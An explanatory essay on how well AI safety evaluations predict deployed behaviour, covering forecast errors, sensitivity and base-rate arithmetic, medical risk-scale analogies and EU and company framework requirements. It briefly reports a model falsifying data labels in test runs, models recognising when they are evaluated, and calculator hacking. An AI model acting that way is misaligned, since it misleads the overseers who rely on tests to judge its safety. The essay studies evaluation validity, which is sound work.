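> The grader flagged 39.0 of every 100,000 replies, 2.2 times GPT-5.2's rate. We predicted a rise, but our forecast was too low by a factor of 1.6. Assuming no change would have been too low by a factor of 2.2, and our estimate from Challenging Prompts, 18.6 per 100,000, was too low by a factor of 2.1. At the observed rate, 100 million replies would include 39,000 flagged replies, about 13,900 more than we forecast. The rise was 21 per 100,000, with a 95% interval of about 14 to 29, so we are adding reviewers. Our forecast for hateful content was one of our better ones. Across all 20 behaviors, our forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming no change, and we badly underestimated calculator hacking. For disallowed content, when we predicted a change by a factor of at least 1.5, we have now been right about its direction in 10 out of 12 cases.

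A company that wanted to oversell the same result could write: "Our simulation, whose forecasts correlate .91 with real-world rates, correctly predicted the rise in hateful content, so we can rely on it to predict how safe the next model will be." The correlation and the prediction are both real, but the .91 mostly reflects that some behaviors are more common than others, and one correct prediction doesn't show that the simulation will be reliable for the next model. The sentence also omits that the simulation predicted only about a third of the rise.

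The live rate was 55% higher than forecast, and the method had no significant advantage over assuming no change (*p* = .66), but these results don't show that the method is uninformative. The *p*-value is for an average over 20 behaviors that gives the most common ones the most weight, and for hateful content the forecast was clearly closer than assuming no change. A *p*-value of .66 also doesn't show that the method has no advantage. To argue that any advantage is too small to matter, a critic would need to say how large an advantage would be worth having and then show that the data rule it out.

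Evaluators should commit to a forecasting method before they see the outcome. Multiplying GPT-5.2's live rate by the simulated change gives 17.8 × (25.1 / 14.3), or about 31, which is closer to the observed 39.0 than the original forecast was. But an evaluator had little reason to prefer this method in advance, because for the two previous releases it would have given forecasts of 18.9 and 27.7 for hateful content, almost the same as the original 20.2 and 27.6.

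### What OpenAI's 2026 system cards report

OpenAI's recent system cards contain parts of such a statement. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI showed simulated and live rates for the previous model side by side and warned that its estimates sometimes had "significant biases". The comparison and the warning give readers some idea of how far to trust the new forecasts.

The GPT-5.6 card also reports a measure of the simulation's quality. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on GPT-5.5's own conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2. This figure is useful, but readers could mistake it for the accuracy of the forecasts. It excludes errors from changes in what people ask and from any problems simulating a new model, both of which can affect a real forecast.

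In the section on disallowed content for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports scores on difficult prompts and warns that the failure rates don't represent ordinary traffic, but it doesn't forecast the ordinary rates. The forecast for internal coding work is better documented. OpenAI gives the number of flags for each model and the number of tasks, so anyone can calculate an interval.

The same card has a good example of caution about a striking result. Apollo Research found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of one test, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. But Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because the model often mentioned being evaluated and Apollo had only three days to test it.

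The GPT-5.6 and Astra cards both include a claim about medical tests that is much harder to assess. OpenAI says that improvements on HealthBench Professional, which tests models on clinicians' tasks, have been "much more predictive" of improvements on other internal evaluations than older versions of HealthBench. This is a claim about validity, but the cards don't give a correlation, the number of models or the names of the other evaluations. The criterion is also performance on other tests, which may not predict what happens to patients.

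Outsiders could check more of these claims if companies released the underlying data. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) proposes that developers publish each test question with the models' responses and scores, where law and ethics allow. To show that this is feasible, it presents a collection of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models. Such data can reveal faulty questions and tests that have become too easy, but outsiders can measure how well a test predicts behavior in deployment only if companies also publish outcomes from live traffic, as Williams and colleagues did for each of their 20 behaviors.

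## When low validity should block a conclusion

A developer can report a weak test result accurately and still draw a conclusion from it that the test can't support. Whether a test's validity is too low depends on how the developer wants to use the result. A test might be good enough for choosing between two models but far too weak to establish that either is safe.

### What the test is for

Ranking two models requires the least predictive validity. If the developer will release one of them regardless, any test that improves the choice enough to cover its cost is worth using. But a ranking only compares the models with each other, so the model ranked safer could still be dangerous.

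A test that ranks models perfectly can still be too inaccurate to estimate a rate. GPT-5.4 failed about 330 times as often on the harassment prompts in Challenging Prompts as it did in live traffic. The acceptable error depends on the claim. A forecast of 10 to 60 hateful replies per 100,000 would support a claim that the rate is below 100, but not that it is below 30.

A developer may also use a test to trigger a precaution, such as extra monitoring. A model that the test flags then has to be likely enough to be dangerous to justify the precaution. A test can meet this standard even if it misses most dangerous models, as long as it rarely flags harmless ones. Barnett and Thiergart point out a similar asymmetry in tests of ability, where success is much stronger evidence than failure. A model that completes a hacking task can do at least that much, but a model that doesn't complete it might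 still be able to.

Ruling out a severe harm is much harder, because the test must catch nearly every dangerous model. Barnett and Thiergart argue that a stand-in task can do this only if a model that can't do the task is also unable to cause the harm. They think developers might be able to justify that assumption for misuse by people, if the evaluators understand the threats as well as the attackers do. They don't see how anyone could justify it for a model acting on its own, because the model might find a way to cause the harm without the tested skill.

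### A release threshold of 2%

Suppose 5% of candidate models would cause a serious incident if released, and the developer accepts a risk below 2%. A test's *sensitivity* is the share of dangerous models that fail it, and its *specificity* is the share of harmless models that pass it.

If 50 of 1,000 candidate models are dangerous and a test has a sensitivity and specificity of 80%, then 40 of the dangerous models and 190 of the harmless ones will fail it. The test's *positive predictive value* is therefore about 17%, because 40 of the 230 models that fail are dangerous. Of the 770 models that pass, 10 are dangerous, or 1.3%, so the *negative predictive value* is 98.7%. The developer couldn't release any of the models without the test, because each has a 5% risk of being dangerous, but can release those that pass.

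If sensitivity and specificity are only 60%, the risk is about 7% after a fail and 3.4% after a pass. A pass lowers the risk by about a third, but both figures are above the 2% threshold, so neither result changes the decision and the developer cannot cite a pass as grounds for release.

The general rule uses odds, which are the probability of danger divided by the probability of no danger:

odds after a pass = odds before × (1 − sensitivity) / specificity

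odds after a fail = odds before × sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

For a pass to lower the risk that a model is unsafe from 5% to 2%, unsafe models must pass at no more than 0.39 times the rate of safe models. A test with equal sensitivity and specificity meets this requirement if both are at least about 72%.

High specificity can't make up for low sensitivity when the aim is reassurance. Even if the test with 60% sensitivity never flagged a harmless model, the risk after a pass would be 2.06%, still slightly too high. If a test has 30% sensitivity and 99% specificity, a fail raises the risk from 5% to 61%, which would justify an expensive precaution, but a pass lowers it only to 3.6%.

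### Other base rates and other costs

The same test can be decisive for one group of models and irrelevant for another. The table shows the risk after each result for four base rates:

| Dangerous before testing | 80% test, fail | 80% test, pass | 60% test, fail | 60% test, pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.9% | 0.3% | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| 2.5% | 9.3% | 0.6% | 3.7% | 1.7% |
| 5% | 17.4% | 1.3% | 7.3% | 3.4% |
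| 10% | 30.8% | 2.7% | 14.3% | 6.9% |

With a 2% threshold, the 80% test can change the decision when the base rate is between about 0.5% and 7.5%. The 60% test can change it only when the base rate is between about 1.3% and 3%, which is already close to the threshold.

The 2% threshold itself should come from costs. It is the right one if an incident would do 49 times as much damage as holding back a harmless model. Count each harmless model held back as 1 unit of cost and each incident as 49. For every 100 candidates, the policies then cost:

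- 245 units if the developer releases everything
- 95 units if it releases nothing
- 68 units if it releases the models that pass the 80% test
- 136 units if it releases the models that pass the 60% test

Releasing models because they passed the weak test is therefore worse than releasing nothing. But if the company was going to release everything anyway, using the weak test to stop the models that fail would reduce the loss from 245 to 136. A weak test is therefore worth running to block models that fail, even though passing it doesn't justify a release.

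A more serious harm requires a far more accurate test. If an incident would be 9,999 times as bad as holding back a harmless model, the highest acceptable risk is 1 in 10,000. With a 5% risk before testing, a pass would lower the risk that far only if sensitivity and specificity were both about 99.8%.

Precautions can have much higher thresholds. Suppose a company already uses its models internally, and monitoring one of them more closely would cost $1.2 million and prevent half the damage from a $40 million incident. Monitoring is worthwhile if the risk is above 6%. A fail on the 60% test would justify monitoring, because it raises the risk from 5% to 7.3%. If monitoring cost only $600,000, the threshold would be 3%, and it would be worth monitoring every model, including those that had passed.

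### Base rates in psychological testing

Meehl and Rosen (1955) argued in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores* that a psychological test is efficient only if it leads to more correct decisions than the base rates alone would. They also complained that this was difficult or impossible to check for most published clinical tests.

By their standard, the 80% test looks poor. It is right 80% of the time, while calling every model harmless would be right 95% of the time. A fail is more likely to be right than wrong only when more than 20% of the models are dangerous.

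Yet the test is worth using in the release example because its mistakes are less serious. It makes 200 mistakes in 1,000 models instead of 50, but 190 of them hold back a harmless model. Counting correct decisions is a good check when both kinds of error matter about equally, which they don't for severe harms.

### Choosing a few from many

In 1939 H. C. Taylor and J. T. Russell published tables that help employers decide whether a hiring test is worth using. The tables combine the test's correlation with job success, the share of applicants who would succeed if hired without the test, and the share the employer will hire. The statistical software *Taylor Russell Tables* calculates the same figures under the assumption that scores and performance follow a bivariate normal distribution.

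If test scores correlate .30 with job performance and half the applicants are suitable, about 71% of the people hired will be suitable when an employer hires the top-scoring 10%, compared with 52% when it hires the top 90%. A test with a modest correlation can therefore help a lot when the employer can turn most applicants away.

The same calculation can be applied to AI models. If 5% of candidates are dangerous and safety scores correlate .30 with safety in use, about 1.2% of the top-scoring tenth will be dangerous, compared with 4.2% of the top-scoring nine-tenths. In theory, this weak test could justify releasing the top tenth under the 2% threshold.

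AI developers are probably much closer to the second case. They finish few models and release many of them. Ten versions from one training run may share the same fault, and then choosing the best one doesn't help. The 1.2% also depends on the bell curve fitting the most dangerous models, where there is the least data to check it.

### The UK guideline on suicide risk scales

In medicine, an official body has blocked the use of weak tests. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) issues guidelines for health care in England. According to the University of Manchester's *Clinical guidelines on risk assessment*, NICE advised in its 2022 guideline on self-harm that staff should not use risk scales to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, or to decide who gets treatment and who goes home.

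Steeg, Quinlivan and colleagues (2018), in *Accuracy of risk scales for predicting repeat self-harm and suicide*, applied four such scales to the records of 4,000 hospital visits for self-harm in England. Within six months, 28% of the visits were followed by another episode. In the table, which is calculated from the study's counts, "flagged" means anything above low risk:

| Scale | Sensitivity | Specificity | Repeated, if flagged | Repeated, if low risk |
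|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manchester Self-Harm Rule | 98% | 15% | 31% | 5% |
| ReACT Self-Harm Rule | 94% | 23% | 33% | 9% |
| SAD PERSONS | 31% | 71% | 30% | 28% |
| Modified SAD PERSONS | 10% | 89% | 27% | 28% |

The two SAD PERSONS scales predicted repeat self-harm about as well as chance. The Manchester rule flagged 89% of visits, so a flag gave very little information, but patients it rated low-risk were much less likely to have another episode.

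But the data from Steeg and colleagues give no reason to think that a low-risk result on the Manchester rule was also reassuring about suicide. Of the 3,962 visits they could follow up, 18 were followed by a suicide, at a rate of 0.44% after a low-risk result and 0.46% after a flag. Eighteen deaths are too few to compare these rates precisely. A developer who has validated a safety test on common, mild failures should be just as cautious about using it to rule out a catastrophe.

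*Predicting suicidal behaviours using clinical instruments* (Carter, Milner and colleagues, 2018) pooled 70 studies of scales and biological tests used to predict suicidal behaviour. Of the patients labeled high risk, 5.5% later died by suicide and 26.3% harmed themselves again. Low base rates explain much of this low predictive value. The paper cites Pokorny's calculation that, among psychiatric inpatients with a suicide rate of 0.5% a year, even a test with 99% sensitivity and specificity would have a positive predictive value of only 33%.

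Positive predictive value describes only a tool's high-risk results, but people sometimes read it as overall accuracy. For example, the *Letter to Education Providers and Members of Psychological Professions Workforce Stakeholder Group* (2023) states that suicide risk tools have a positive predictive value below 5%, "which means they are wrong over 95% of the time". Pokorny's imaginary test would misclassify two-thirds of the patients it flagged but classify 99% of all patients correctly.

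The NICE committee based its recommendation mostly on its own experience, including its knowledge that the tools predict poorly, rather than on a review of these accuracy figures. NICE's *Evidence review for risk assessment and formulation* (2022) included only two studies, which compared assessments by different kinds of staff. The committee was especially worried that services would use a low score to withhold care.

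Carter and colleagues also oppose using the scales to allocate treatment, but they accept that how accurate a test must be depends on how its result will be used. A test needs a very high positive predictive value to justify admitting someone to a hospital against their will, but a much lower one to justify offering a brief therapy that is unlikely to do harm.

The accuracy a test needs to justify an inexpensive intervention can be surprisingly low. *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* (Seyedsalehi and Fazel, 2024) describes an economic study of primary care in the United States. With a specificity of 95%, a test could justify safety planning and follow-up phone calls if 0.8% of the people it flagged would attempt suicide. For a course of therapy, the figure was 1.7%. *Improving Suicide Prevention in Primary Care* estimates that the cheaper option needs a sensitivity of about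 16% at a specificity of 94%.

A test like that misses five out of six people who will attempt suicide, and a negative result lowers the odds of an attempt by only about 11%. A positive result could be a good reason to call someone, but a negative result would be a very bad reason not to. The accuracy figures therefore support NICE's ban on using scores to deny care more strongly than they support its ban on using them for any prediction.

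### Does blocking weak evidence leave only opinion?

Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2026), in *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention*, accuse NICE of replacing weak evidence with its committee's opinions. They point out that NICE's review question excluded studies of the tools' predictive accuracy, and argue that nobody has tested whether clinicians deny care more often when they use a tool than when they rely on their own judgment. Fazel helped develop several newer tools, so he has a stake in the argument, but the criticism seems fair.

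A developer can still use the evidence when a conclusion is blocked. After a pass on the 60% test, the developer's best estimate of the risk is 3.4%, and it should use that estimate, which is too high for release.

Several weak tests can also provide strong evidence together. If three different 60% tests make their mistakes independently, a model that passes all three has a risk of about 1.5%, which is low enough. Independence is hard to achieve in AI safety tests. If the same grader scores all three, or the model recognizes all three as tests, the second and third passes may add almost no evidence.

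The 5% base rate is also partly opinion, since very few models have caused serious incidents. Suppose one expert thinks 1% of candidates are dangerous and another thinks 10% are. After a model passes the 80% test, they would put its risk at 0.3% and 2.7%, so they would still disagree about release. If sensitivity and specificity were 85%, even the second expert's estimate would fall below 2%. A better test makes the decision depend less on whose opinion the developer chooses, so improving the test seems better than lowering the bar.

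### Can anyone know the validity before deployment?

Nobody can measure how well a test predicts a new model's behavior in deployment until people have used the model. Barnett and Thiergart note that evaluators don't yet have a track record of accurate forecasts about future models, and may have few generations of models in which to build one before models become dangerous.

Developers can try a test on earlier models with known faults, or on models they have deliberately given one. Such checks can at least expose a bad test, as when Apollo found its early-warning tests for scheming too inaccurate for high-stakes decisions.

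Showing that a test is good is much harder. Suppose a test catches four out of five models known to be dangerous. Its estimated sensitivity is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 38% to 96%. Even if the developer knew that the specificity was 80% and the base rate 5%, the risk after a pass could be anywhere from 0.2% to 3.9%. To be 95% confident that the sensitivity is high enough for the 2% threshold, the developer would need to see the test catch nine dangerous models out of nine. Faults that researchers plant may also be easier to find than ones that arise by accident.

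A long run of clean test conversations can't establish how sensitive an evaluation is to failures in deployment, because it only puts an upper limit on the model's estimated failure rate under test conditions. If the sensitivity is unknown, the developer shouldn't assume it is adequate.

The developer might still be able to release the model on other grounds. If the possible harm is mild and reversible, the developer can start with a small group of users, monitor them closely and learn how well the test predicted the model's behavior. This approach doesn't work for harm that a single user could cause on the first day.

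### Would a strict bar reward developers who never check?

Suppose a company measures its test's sensitivity, finds that it is 60%, and is then not allowed to cite a pass as evidence that a model is safe to release. A competitor that never measured its own test's sensitivity can still cite its passes. The first company is worse off for having paid for a validation study, so other companies will probably skip theirs.

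The obvious fix is to treat a pass as uninformative when the test's validity is unknown. A risk estimated at 5% before the test would then stay at 5% after a pass, and a company could cite the pass as evidence of safety only if it showed that passing predicts safe behavior in deployment. Failures should still count as warnings, because they show that the model is capable of dangerous behavior.

This gives companies a different bad incentive, to avoid testing altogether, because passes count for nothing and failures count against them. The bar therefore works only if someone also requires the tests. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish the assumptions behind their evaluations and justify them to outside experts. Development would stop if an evaluation revealed an unacceptable danger or if the experts found the justification inadequate. Developers would still run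 evaluations whose assumptions nobody can justify, but could not use them to argue that a model is safe.

The proposal could hold back many harmless models. In the release example, 95 of every 100 candidates are harmless, and a developer without an adequate test would have to hold them all back. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad the incident would be, so the requirement makes more sense for catastrophic harms than for rudeness.

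### What the EU code and company frameworks require

Developers of general-purpose AI models can sign the European Union's code of practice as one way to comply with its AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarizes the code's requirements for *elicitation*, the effort to get a model to show what it can do. Signatories must use at least state-of-the-art methods that minimize both underestimates of the model's abilities and deception by the model. The methods must also match the abilities of people who might misuse the model and the setting in which the developer expects people to use it.

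These requirements should make tests more sensitive and more like deployment, but a developer could meet them without comparing a forecast with what happened after release.

"State of the art" is also a relative standard. If the best available test has a sensitivity and specificity of 60%, a developer who uses it meets the standard, but a pass still leaves a risk of 3.4% in the example. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) says that signatories will often have to match or exceed this standard, but it makes an exception where a less advanced method is enough to rule out a systemic risk conclusively. A developer who relies on that exception claims to have ruled out a severe harm, which requires the strongest evidence of validity.

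In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared the elicitation requirements with the practices of eight AI companies. The practices it recorded include giving models a flexible limit on how much text they can generate in hacking tests, and reporting whether a model succeeded in any of five tries. Both make a test less likely to miss an ability, but neither measures how often tests miss one.

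Company frameworks have also relied on assumptions about validity that are hard to check. Barnett and Thiergart found that the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's 2024 Frontier Safety Framework explicitly relied on a "safety buffer", a gap between the first warning signs and the dangerous ability. If both appear at once, or if the gap is shorter than the time between tests, a model could become dangerous right after passing. METR's (2025) template for companies drafting frameworks under the EU code has separate headings for choosing suitable evaluations and conducting them rigorously. A company could use the first to explain why a test suits a particular conclusion.

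The code also requires developers to report each model's risks, safeguards and external evaluations before release, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Developers could include each test's estimated sensitivity and the number of dangerous models used to estimate it. If that number is zero, as it will be for many catastrophic harms, a regulator would know not to accept a pass as evidence that the harm won't happen.
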